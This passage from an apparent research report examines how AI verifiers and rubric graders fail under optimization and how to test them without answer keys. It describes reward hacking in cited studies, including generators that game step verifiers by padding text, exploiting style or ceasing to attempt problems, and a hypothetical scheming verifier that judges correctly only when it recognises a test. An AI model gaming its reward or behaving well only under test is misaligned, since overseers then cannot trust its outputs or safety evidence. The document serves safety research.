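A commenter under the post raised a concern much like that of Bowkis and colleagues, arguing that science can be trusted because different groups make different mistakes and criticise each other, and that research by copies of one model loses this protection. The research also requires fuzzy judgements throughout, down to which results to plot, so nobody can isolate them and check them separately. And as models go beyond what people can do, human data will give them less guidance about good judgement.

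Leike agreed that correlated errors are a worry. He expects a period in which people still evaluate the important results and can adjust the models' instructions when they see a repeated mistake. He thinks most of the small judgement calls don't matter much, but he called improving performance on fuzzy tasks one of the plan's biggest weak points. On the last point, he replied that a human-level automated researcher needn't go far beyond human ability, so developers can train it on data from human researchers.

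The reply about human evaluation works only for mistakes that people can recognise once they look. If reviewers share a mistake with the models, nobody will see anything to correct. The commenter added that an agent that reads and writes many papers' worth of research in a week will develop its own sense of what is worth pursuing, as experienced scientists do, and may be unable to explain it. Developers would then have to let the agent steer the research using judgements they can't assess, or give up some of the speed that made automation attractive.

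## Does a verifier stay reliable when models are trained to satisfy it?

Most of the verifiers above judged outputs that were generated independently of the verifier's scores. Wrong outputs that score very well may be too rare to affect a verifier's measured accuracy, but keeping only the highest-scoring outputs, or training a generator to earn high scores, favors them.

### Picking the highest score

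Suppose half of a generator's outputs are correct, and a verifier ranks outputs perfectly except that 1 per cent of them are wrong yet score higher than any correct one. Its AUROC is 0.98, far better than the 0.776 that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached in Richardson's study. Best-of-N will pick one of the bad outputs whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability

$$P = 1 - 0.99^N$$

The verifier's pick is wrong 15 per cent of the time with 16 outputs, 47 per cent with 64 and 92 per cent with 256. A random pick would be wrong half the time, so the verifier helps a lot with 16 outputs, barely helps with 64, and is worse than picking at random with 256.

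The calculation assumes that bad outputs are equally common on every problem. If they all came from a tenth of the problems, best-of-256 would fail on about that tenth and do well on the rest. The verifier's accuracy on ordinary outputs would look the same in both cases.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score for an output *y* as a sum of true quality, bias and random noise:

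$$J(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + B(y) + \varepsilon$$

Choosing the highest score favours outputs where any of the three terms is large. Scoring each output several times would average out the noise but not the bias.

Hou and colleagues also got worse results in practice when they gave their verifiers more solutions to choose from. Step-by-step search selects many times within a single solution, and *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) describes logically flawed steps that get high scores in such a search.

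### Longer steps, higher scores

One bias that researchers have measured in verifiers favors longer text. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) repeated or padded solution steps without changing their meaning, and step verifiers gave the longer versions higher scores. To correct for this, they subtract a small penalty for every token, train a second model to estimate how much of a score is due to length, and train the verifier so that its scores correlate less with length.

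When a 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each MATH500 problem, the correction raised best-of-16 accuracy from 44.8 to 49.2 per cent, a gain of 22 problems, and cut the average length of the chosen solutions from 556 to 313 tokens. With two weaker generators, accuracy rose by only 0.2 and 1.0 points. The penalty alone shortened the Llama model's chosen solutions but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because it also penalized long steps that the solutions needed.

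Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, found almost no length bias in two verifiers that score individual steps. Making solutions wordier changed their scores by −0.01 and −0.03 on average. However, Zheng and colleagues had used a version of their correction to raise accuracy from 45.0 to 49.0 per cent in the Qwen2.5-Math-PRM family, which includes one of these two verifiers. The studies used different solutions, which may explain the disagreement. An average over all solutions could also hide a bias that affects only the few highest scores.

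Anyone can test for length bias without an answer key by comparing two versions of the same step, but the full correction needs labels showing which steps are correct.

### What training adds

Best-of-N does not change the generator, so bad outputs stay as rare as before, whereas reinforcement learning makes high-scoring outputs more common. If those outputs score highly because of the verifier's mistakes, the result is reward hacking, in which the reward rises while the quality developers care about stagnates or falls.

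Developers can limit this with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Suppose bad outputs start as a share *p* of all outputs and score $\Delta$ higher than the rest, which all score the same. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best trade-off between score and penalty raises their share to

$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta}}{p\,e^{\Delta/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

If *p* is 1 per cent and $\Delta$ is 0.2, the share becomes 7 per cent when $\beta$ is 0.1, 36 per cent when it is 0.05, and over 99 per cent when it is 0.02. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) notes that, in practice, training often uses little or no such penalty.

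Some verifier errors are easier to exploit than others. *Wrong the Same Way* contrasts studies in which training tolerated verifier noise of up to 20 per cent with others in which reward hacking increased. Its own experiments suggest that the outcome depends on how many problems the same mistake works on. Hacking increased when one kind of wrong answer earned rewards on many problems, and the effect disappeared when each problem had its own copy of the model. *Checking the Checkers* concludes that random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a generator can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. A verifier with a low error rate could therefore do more damage than one with a higher rate if its errors follow a pattern.

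A verifier can also lose accuracy simply because the generator improves. *Checking the Checkers* cites a verifier that rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17 per cent of those from a strong one.

### Step verifiers as the reward

Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter generator on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American school maths competition, with a step verifier's score as the only reward. With a small verifier from the Skywork series, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3 or 4 per cent. With a 7B Qwen verifier, the score reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. This generator had stopped attempting the problems, so its responses contained no wrong steps. One of the generators trained by Gadetsky and colleagues had learnt to do something similar.

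To measure how much of the Skywork score came from style, the team reworded the trained generator's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472, so style accounted for 43 per cent of the gain. The same kind of rewording had lowered a larger Skywork verifier's scores on ordinary solutions by only 0.02 on average, so testing only ordinary solutions would have made style seem to matter little.

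This was a harsh test, because such a small generator solves almost none of these problems, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce. *Stop Summation* (2025) reports better results with other generators, including a 7B mathematics model. It attributes much of the trouble to the usual practice of adding up the scores of later steps, which can reward a generator for writing extra steps that score well. If every step scores 0.9, for example, ten steps total 9 and three total 2.7. Training with summed scores collapsed almost immediately. Using the lowest score among the later steps instead gave results comparable to training with an answer key, in 30 per cent as many training steps.

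That rule doesn't fully prevent hacking, since Tiwari and colleagues' Qwen verifier also used the lowest step score. In *Stop Summation*, drawing 10 per cent of rewards from an answer key reduced hacking further and produced the best model. *VeriGate* (2026) relies more heavily on the key and uses step scores only when checking final answers gives the generator nothing to learn from. When the step verifier replaced the answer check, the scores it gave rose quickly but the answers barely improved.

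Accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor predictor of which verifier will stay most reliable during training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that models used as verifiers checked mathematics more accurately than rule-based programs did, but were easier to exploit during training. Verifiers that score directly were much more robust than those that write an assessment first. Yet verifiers that write an assessment first did best in Lee and colleagues' tests across 14 subjects.

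### Rubric graders as the reward

For work without an answer key, developers often train on scores from a model that applies a rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7B generator on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong grader. Every 25 training steps, they measured what share of the criteria the grader had newly marked as satisfied were ones that three stronger models all rejected.

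| Grader used in training | Agreement with the panel before training, medicine / science (%) | New credits the panel rejected, medicine (%) | New credits the panel rejected, science (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.9 / 75.8 | 39, rising to 65 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1 / 92.1 | 15 to 21, no upward trend | 19 to 28, no upward trend |

By the end of training with GPT-4o-mini, most of the apparent progress in both subjects was false by the panel's standard. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the generator trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving.

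Even the strong grader couldn't make up for a poor rubric. In its medical run, the panel preferred the trained generator's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original generator's answers on 78.4 per cent when it didn't. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points on a seven-point scale, but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 per cent of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9 per cent was for checking facts or penalising unwanted content.

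A rubric for the release decision that gives points for covering certain topics would have the same imbalance. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports that judges sometimes give high marks to empty assurances that contain none of the required content.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed an 8B generator over 600 training steps, using GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. In medicine, the generator's score from the training judge rose to 72 per cent, while its score from the stronger judge peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then declined. In science, its score from the stronger judge fell from 67.5 to about 46 per cent. Yang and colleagues note that Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall with learned reward models in 2023.

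The proposed remedy is to drop a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. Dropping half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent in science and from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent in medicine. The science score still fell by 16 points from its peak. Stopping training at the peak would have worked better, but finding the peak required the stronger judge.

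These studies estimate true quality with stronger models, which may share some of the training judge's mistakes. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) avoids this problem by turning written policies into programs that check both a decision and the reason for it. These programs measure reward hacking exactly, but only for policies precise enough to program.

### Better on the training questions, worse on new ones

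Reward hacking can be hard to see even when developers measure accuracy. Lin (2026), in *When Good Verifiers Go Bad*, trained models that answer questions about images. A model wrote four answers to each question, and one of two Gemini models scored them. Training favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest and used no answer key.

On MathVista, a set of math problems with images, this raised accuracy by 9.6 points on the training questions and by 8.0 points on new ones. Lin then applied the same method with three generators and two verifiers to MMMU, which covers college subjects.

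| Average change over six MMMU combinations | Training questions | New questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier chooses the preferred answer | +3.52 points | −1.42 points |
| Answer key chooses the preferred answer | +6.67 points | +0.80 points |

A laboratory without an answer key would see only the verifier's scores. Even with correct answers to the training questions, it would be misled in three of the six combinations, because accuracy rose on those questions but fell on new ones. Detecting those declines would require correct answers to questions kept out of training.

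The average decline of 1.42 points is small and uncertain. It amounts to about three of the 200 new questions, and all six combinations were tested on the same 200. In a repeat on ScienceQA, another set of questions with images, scores rose 5.1 points on training questions and fell 1.2 points on 300 new ones. The evidence that gains on training questions fail to carry over is stronger than the evidence of harm.

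The second row of the table also shows that the verifier wasn't the only problem, since training on correct preferences carried over poorly too. Lin separates the two causes by comparing the directions in which different labels push the model's parameters. Let *F* be the cosine of the angle between the push from the verifier's choices and the push from correct choices on the same questions. Let *T* be the cosine between the push from correct choices on training questions and on new ones. The cosine between the verifier's push and the ideal push for new questions is then at least

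$$FT - \sqrt{1-F^2}\sqrt{1-T^2}$$

On MathVista, *F* was 0.76 and *T* was 0.78, so the guaranteed minimum was 0.19. The measured value was 0.61. In one MMMU combination, *F* was 0.38 and *T* was 0.31, so the formula did not guarantee a positive value. The measured value was −0.13, which means the verifier was pushing the model slightly in the wrong direction. Calculating any of these cosines requires correct answers.

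### Ranking, training and release

The different uses of a verifier put very different amounts of pressure on it.

| Use | Outputs competing for a high score | Does the generator adapt to the verifier? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ranking finished outputs | Often 8 to 64 per problem, sometimes hundreds | No |
| Training reward | All outputs over hundreds of training steps | Yes |
| Release decision | One argument, or every draft the staff submit | Depends on how the staff and their AI systems wrote it |

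A release decision puts the least pressure on the verifier when staff submit a single argument and nobody involved has seen the verifier's scores before. If staff revise the argument until it scores above 0.9, the process is close to best-of-N sampling. If each draft independently had a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and still scoring above 0.9, there would be an 18 per cent chance of at least one such argument among twenty drafts.

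Even a first draft of the argument could exploit this verifier's mistakes if developers had trained the AI systems that help write it to satisfy this verifier or a similar one. An error would also do far more harm here than in ranking, where it affects the answer to one problem.

### Retraining, restraint and second opinions

One response to reward hacking is to keep retraining the verifier on the generator's latest outputs. *$V_1$* (2026) does this for code by training one model both to write programs and to judge them. Its reward for judging depends on whether its verdicts match the true results. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a method that needs fewer labels. It checks some responses for correctness and uses the results to correct the direction of training. In the paper's language-model experiment, the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell, and the correction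 reversed that trend.

Both methods need reference answers for at least some current outputs, so they suit work that takes a lot of effort to check, but not work that nobody can check. *MetaRubric* instead revises its grading criteria in response to the generator's errors, so it doesn't need reference answers. Something still has to recognise those errors, though.

Developers can also limit how hard they optimise, by sampling fewer outputs, penalising drift or stopping early. They can do this without an answer key, but they usually need one to choose the right limit. In the example of the verifier with an AUROC of 0.98, sampling 16 outputs was safer than sampling 256 only because of how common the bad outputs were.

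Mahmoud and colleagues offer a partial way round this. They compare how the generator answers with and without the rubric, using only the probabilities it assigns to its own words. The difference shrinks as training teaches the generator to follow the rubric without being shown it. In all four main runs, this signal peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. A laboratory could use it to decide when to stop training without an answer key or a stronger judge, although the team needed the panel to show that it works. It also can't reveal a flaw in the rubric, because it only measures the generator's answers against that rubric.

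Another form of restraint is to train only on verdicts the verifier is confident about. Lin kept a pair of answers only if the preferred one scored at least 0.9, which changed the average result on new MMMU questions from −1.42 to +0.98 points. The filter uses no answer key, but it assumes that answers with higher scores are more often correct, and a laboratory can't check this on new work without a key.

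Using several verifiers is the most attractive option for work without an answer key, because a generator then has to satisfy them all. Suppose two verifiers each give top scores to 1 per cent of wrong outputs. If their mistakes are independent, 0.01 per cent of wrong outputs get top scores from both, and a sample of 256 wrong outputs has a 2.5 per cent chance of containing at least one of these. If half of each verifier's mistakes are shared, that chance rises to 72 per cent.

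Evidence on how much real verifiers' errors overlap is mixed. The two verifiers that Tiwari and colleagues used as rewards failed in different ways, one favouring elaborate but flawed reasoning and the other favouring responses with almost no content. They suggest combining verifiers with complementary strengths. Mahmoud and colleagues' weak grader wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as their strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly identical. This makes it less likely that the graders' errors were independent, though it doesn't prove that they erred on the same answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) lists groups of reward models among the common defences, and a 2024 paper by Eisenstein and colleagues, which Yang and colleagues cite, concludes that such groups reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

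A laboratory can see when several verifiers disagree, even without an answer key. But when they agree, it can't tell whether they are all right or all making the same mistake without some cases where it knows the answer.

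## How can a verifier be tested where there is no answer key?

Suppose a laboratory wants to show that its verifier accepts fewer than 1 per cent of flawed arguments. If the true rate were exactly 1 per cent, the verifier would reject all of *n* independent flawed arguments with probability $0.99^n$. For 95 per cent confidence, that probability has to be below 5 per cent, so

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298$$

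As a rule of thumb, if *n* cases contain no errors, the error rate is below 3/*n*. The staff in the opening example used this rule to infer from 3,000 conversations without misbehaviour that the rate of misbehaviour was below 0.1 per cent.

Three hundred cases are enough only if the verifier makes no mistakes. With one mistake, the laboratory needs about 470. A verifier that really accepts 0.5 per cent of flawed arguments has only a 22 per cent chance of rejecting 300 in a row, so it would usually fail this test despite meeting the target. The cases must also be independent. If the 300 arguments come in 30 groups of ten, and verdicts within a group have a correlation of 0.5, they are worth about 55 independent cases, which can show only that the rate is below roughly 5.5 per cent.

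Somebody also has to know that each of these arguments is flawed. An uncheckable task has no arguments that are known to be flawed, so researchers have to test the verifier on something else and judge how far the result applies to the real task.

### Transfer in loosely similar cases

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, proposed testing reward models on changes between training and test data that loosely resemble the step from checkable to uncheckable work, but where the answers are known. They built 69 pairs of training and test sets. In each, the reward model sees an instruction and two responses and has to pick the response that follows the instruction better, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

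| What changes | Training examples | Test examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Python programming | US history |
| Difficulty | Easy pattern puzzles | Much harder pattern puzzles |
| Quality | Programs with one bug against programs with four or more | Pairs of better programs |
| Misleading cue | The better response is shorter | The better response is longer |
| Temptation | Ordinary instructions and exam questions | Instructions that mention a reward for disobeying |

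At first the results looked very good. After training on programming, a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model judged 84 per cent of the history pairs correctly. After training on easy puzzles, it scored 75 per cent on the hard ones. The paper describes the 75 per cent as accuracy in one place and as "elicitation" in another. Elicitation means accuracy as a share of what the model can reach when it trains on the hard puzzles themselves. That ceiling was close to 100 per cent for most test sets, so the two readings probably differ little.

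But in the tests with cues and temptations, reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient response when the instruction offered $100 for disobeying. They also favoured responses that repeated common human misconceptions, and accurate answers when the instruction asked for inaccurate ones. Clymer and colleagues concluded that the models had learned to prefer responses that sound like a typical helpful person on the internet, and applied this preference to new cases. On most instructions, it leads to the same verdict as judging whether the response does what the instruction asks.

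A comparison with the base model supports this reading. Clymer and colleagues used a crude rule that picks the response to which the base model assigns the higher probability. The trained reward model chose the same response as this rule on 70 per cent of the test examples, but chose the correct response on only 66 per cent. Larger models did better when the subject or difficulty changed, but not on the tests designed to expose bad habits, although the largest model was only about ten times the size of the smallest.

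The team then compared ways of training on 15 of the hardest pairs. It measured the gain over the crude rule as a share of what the model could reach:

$$\text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

*S* is accuracy on the test set after training on the other set, *Z* is the crude rule's accuracy, and *T* is accuracy after training on the test set's own kind of data. No method could have gained more than about 48 per cent. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4 per cent, and the best method, Mass Mean Shift, gained 12 per cent. Mass Mean Shift finds the average difference in the model's internal activity between good and bad responses, and uses the direction of that difference to judge new responses. It still scored near or below chance on six of the 15 pairs.

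When training and test examples were of the same kind, fine-tuning scored 94 per cent and Mass Mean Shift 86, so a laboratory choosing a method by that accuracy would have wrongly chosen fine-tuning.

These models are old, and every pair in the benchmark sets a clearly good response against a clearly bad one. Later work has filled some of these gaps. *VersaPRM* applies the same type of test to step verifiers in 14 subjects, and Canavan and colleagues added political claims and questions with no correct answer. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass their test by imitating human judgement. The same is true of the other tests, so none of them can show how a verifier behaves where human judgement is wrong.

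### Experts who know the answer

A laboratory can also hide the answer key from everyone making a judgement and give it only to the experts who score the result. This is called sandwiching, because the AI model's ability lies between that of its users and that of the experts. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) traces the idea to Cotra in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues in 2022, and describes the measure as the gap between non-experts' results with the oversight method and experts' results.

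Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a model did better than either the people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers, and participants could question a language model they knew was usually right. The team chose the questions so that the model's first answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

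Participants were right 55 per cent of the time before talking to the model and 71 per cent afterwards. They would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had always copied the model's first answer. They ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had first got wrong, although in 20 of those cases the model supported the right answer when they talked to it. Judging by their overall accuracy, they ended up wrong on roughly 100 of the 576 questions it had first got right. Reading the model's arguments for both answers helped when its first answer was wrong, but didn't significantly raise accuracy overall.

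Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed the data from Bowman's team and found that, on factual questions, people who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The successful participants probably answered for themselves when they knew the answer and copied the model when they didn't. That strategy adds nothing to the model's own accuracy once the model knows everything its users know. A sandwiching experiment with a verifier therefore needs a baseline of people who simply accept the verifier's verdict, to test whether people who use its scores and think about them do better.

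In debate, a more elaborate method, two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested it on little-known scientific and technological developments. They arranged for about half the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, which fits 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The improvement is statistically significant, but the final score is not clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Among language-model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79, though the drop could be due to chance. A method that helps people may therefore do nothing for an automated judge, so a laboratory has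 to test the exact combination of method and judge it plans to use.

Sometimes no single expert knows the answer, but several can each rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) shows how to estimate a system's accuracy from such partial labels. Suppose each question has ten options, and an expert has ruled out one of the nine wrong ones at random. A system that answers wrongly will choose that option one time in nine, so if it chooses the ruled-out option on 2 per cent of the questions, its error rate is about 18 per cent. These labels are easier to get, but showing an error rate below 1 per cent would take about 2,700 questions, instead of 300 with full answers.

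These tests all depend on the experts being right. If Bowkis and colleagues are correct that experts make systematic mistakes about safety evidence, a verifier would score worse in a sandwiching test whenever it avoided one of those mistakes.

### Planted errors

Zubeldia and colleagues, who inserted errors into scientific papers as described above, took several precautions that would also suit a test on safety arguments. They used papers that appeared after every model's training cutoff. They spread twelve errors over three copies of each paper, so that no copy looked unusually bad. They also graded the errors as subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle mathematical error might be a wrong sign on a minor term, while a blatant one would produce a quantity in impossible units. As expected, most reviewers found more of the blatant errors.

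Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all the errors in his first set, so he made the test harder by deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. For example, he removed the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. The best system then found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93.

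All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statements that the study was preregistered and that it reported all its measures and exclusions. A careful referee would ask about unreported measures, but no system did. This weakness matters for the release decision because the laboratory's argument may never mention whether the system being considered for release could recognise a test.

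The share of planted errors a system finds depends heavily on what the researchers plant. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best reviewer found only 27 per cent of the errors in 115 papers, each with one altered finding, result or conclusion. The system had noted some of the missed errors in its working log but left them out of its review. Litvak points out that nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers, so a score on planted errors can't be converted into a score on natural ones. He considered correcting for this by assuming that rarely caught errors are more common than they seem, but the correction fails for errors that no system catches.

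A planted-error test also gives little information about false alarms unless it includes unaltered copies, as the one by Zubeldia and colleagues did. Litvak's best system made 512 comments to find 71 errors, and he did not check whether the other comments were right.

### Agreement between related judgements

Some tests need no answer key because they check whether the verifier's judgements contradict each other. The laboratory's verifier shouldn't score the safety argument higher when it rests on 300 test conversations than when it rests on 3,000. It shouldn't give high scores both to an argument that the system is safe and to an argument that it isn't, and rewording an argument without changing its content shouldn't change the score much.

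Economists have long used such checks in surveys about what people would pay for things with no market price. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) applies their methods to language models. When models vote on whether to accept a tax, for instance, support should fall as the tax rate rises. The oldest models failed this most basic test, and some models voted yes at nearly every tax rate. Failing is informative because answers that ignore the tax rate can't be a sensible response to it. But according to the paper, consistent answers aren't necessarily accurate, and models may have been trained on the economics literature and learned which answers pass the tests.

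Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how much consistency checks miss. They varied questions about finance in ten ways and recorded how often a model's answer stayed the same. Of the wrong answers, 60 per cent were at least 80 per cent consistent. In more than three-quarters of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer every time, so nearly half of all the errors would have passed even a check that required perfect agreement. The pattern appeared in both model families they tested, which suggests that comparing models from different developers would not remove it.

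### Answers that arrive later

Forecasts and replications provide an answer key after a delay. A verifier could score 100 published findings before other teams repeat the experiments, or 100 predictions about how an AI system will behave after release. If it gave each one a score of 0.93, and that score were an accurate probability of being correct, about 93 would turn out right. If the 100 cases were independent, a count anywhere from about 88 to 98 would be consistent with an accurate score.

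When an answer arrives later, a judge still has to decide whether the work matches it. *ShadowMiner v1* (2026) describes a program that generates research hypotheses, and reports that 38.8 per cent of them matched a published paper. OpenAI's o3 model decided what counted as a match, and people had not yet verified its decisions. GPT-5 rejudged 40 of the matches and disagreed with some, so the report treats the rate as dependent on the judge. A match also shows only that somebody published a similar idea, not that the idea is true.

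The main problem with testing a verifier on release decisions is that there are too few of them. A laboratory that released ten systems a year would need 30 years to collect 300 decisions. It could get more cases by splitting each safety argument into separate predictions, such as how often users will ask for a certain kind of help, but predictions about the same release tend to be wrong together. Past cases are also easier than new ones if the verifier's training data included their outcomes. And the failures that matter most may stay hidden for a long time, or be so severe that nobody is able to learn from them.

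### Judging the process as well as the verdict

Scoring a verifier's answers and planting errors for it to find both test its verdicts. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls this output-focused evaluation in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. Process-focused evaluation examines how an output was produced. For example, someone can judge whether a string theory textbook is accurate by checking the derivations, or by finding out who wrote it and how they worked. Most real judgements combine the two. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to think the colleague was trying to get it right, but may have much less reason to think so about an AI system.

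Carlsmith expects direct checks to work well for research that experiments or mathematics can test, and less well for what he calls conceptual research, where people can only think and argue about a claim. He puts safety cases partly in this group, because someone has to combine very different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. When people can no longer judge the output, they have to rely more on evidence about the process.

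For a mathematics-trained verifier, that evidence would include where its labels came from, whether its training rewarded truth or the labellers' approval, and how its accuracy changed on subjects further from mathematics. Researchers could also examine its internal activity to see what its scores depend on. The GENIES experiments compare training methods, so they can show that a method tends to produce judges with a particular flaw, even if nobody can check the judges' verdicts on the real task.

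The main objection is that a system that can tell tests from real use can behave well only in tests. Carlsmith grants that a scheming system could corrupt behavioural evidence this way, and that a system that can control its own internal states might corrupt evidence from those states too. Running many tests doesn't help much. Suppose a verifier would wrongly approve 30 per cent of flawed arguments in real use, but recognises 99 per cent of test cases and judges those correctly. It would approve only 0.3 per cent of the flawed arguments in a test, and would have a 41 per cent chance of rejecting 300 in a row.

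A verifier that reports the truth only where it expects an answer key would have the same problem without any hidden motive, because exam-like tests would measure only how it behaves when it expects a key. Staff can reduce the risk by slipping altered arguments into the verifier's ordinary work and checking whether a simple program can tell them apart from the rest. If the program can, the verifier probably can too, but a more capable verifier might see a difference even when the program can't.

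### A test plan for the release decision

The laboratory could combine these methods to test its mathematics-trained verifier as a judge of safety arguments. It would first collect 200 short arguments from different evaluation reports and alignment papers, all newer than the training data of every model in the test. Nobody knows for certain which of these arguments are sound, so the test doesn't depend on knowing. For each original, staff would write one copy that adds a single flaw and another that changes only the wording. The flawed copy is worse than the original whether or not the original is sound, so the verifier should give it a lower score.

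Each of four flaws goes into 50 of the arguments:

| Flaw | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Invalid inference | 300 conversations without misbehaviour become proof of a rate below 0.1 per cent |
| False premise | The argument misreports the result of an experiment it cites |
| Omission | A sentence admitting that the system may recognise tests disappears |
| Shared assumption | Two analyses of the same conversations become independent evidence |

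Two outside experts read each pair without knowing which copy is damaged. If they disagree on a pair, the laboratory reports it separately, because dropping such pairs would leave only the easy flaws. The laboratory also decides in advance how to combine the verifier's step scores.

The verifier is then compared with four baselines. Two are crude rules: pick the longer copy, and pick the copy to which a base model assigns a higher probability. Both should score about 50 per cent. If either does much better, the editing has revealed the answer, and staff have to rewrite the pairs. The third is the verifier's own base model, with instructions but no training on mathematics, to show how much that training has added. The fourth is a strong general model with a checklist, which the laboratory could use instead of the verifier.

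A smaller test uses sandwiching to check the final verdict. One team trains 40 small models, 20 of them with a hidden fault such as lying about a certain topic. Other staff, who don't know which models are faulty, test each one and write the best case they can that it is safe. The verifier then judges all 40 cases. Even if it rejected all 20 cases for faulty models, that would only show that it wrongly accepts fewer than about 14 per cent of such cases. Small models with planted faults may also differ from a large model whose fault was not planted. But if the verifier approved many of the cases for faulty models, that would be a clear warning.

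The laboratory should write down before the test which results would count against the verifier:

1. It picks the better copy in fewer than 32 of the 50 pairs for any type of flaw. Guessing would reach 32 only about 3 per cent of the time, while a verifier that is right three times in four would reach it about 97 per cent of the time.
2. It beats its own base model by less than 8 percentage points over all 200 pairs. If the two disagree on 60 pairs, a smaller lead could easily be chance.
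3. Rewording an argument moves its score as much as damaging it does.

Judging by evidence from mathematics and peer review, the verifier would probably be best at catching invalid inferences and worst at catching omissions. If it fails on omissions, it should not be used to judge the release decision, even if it catches all 50 invalid inferences, because the laboratory's argument could leave out a fact that undermines it.
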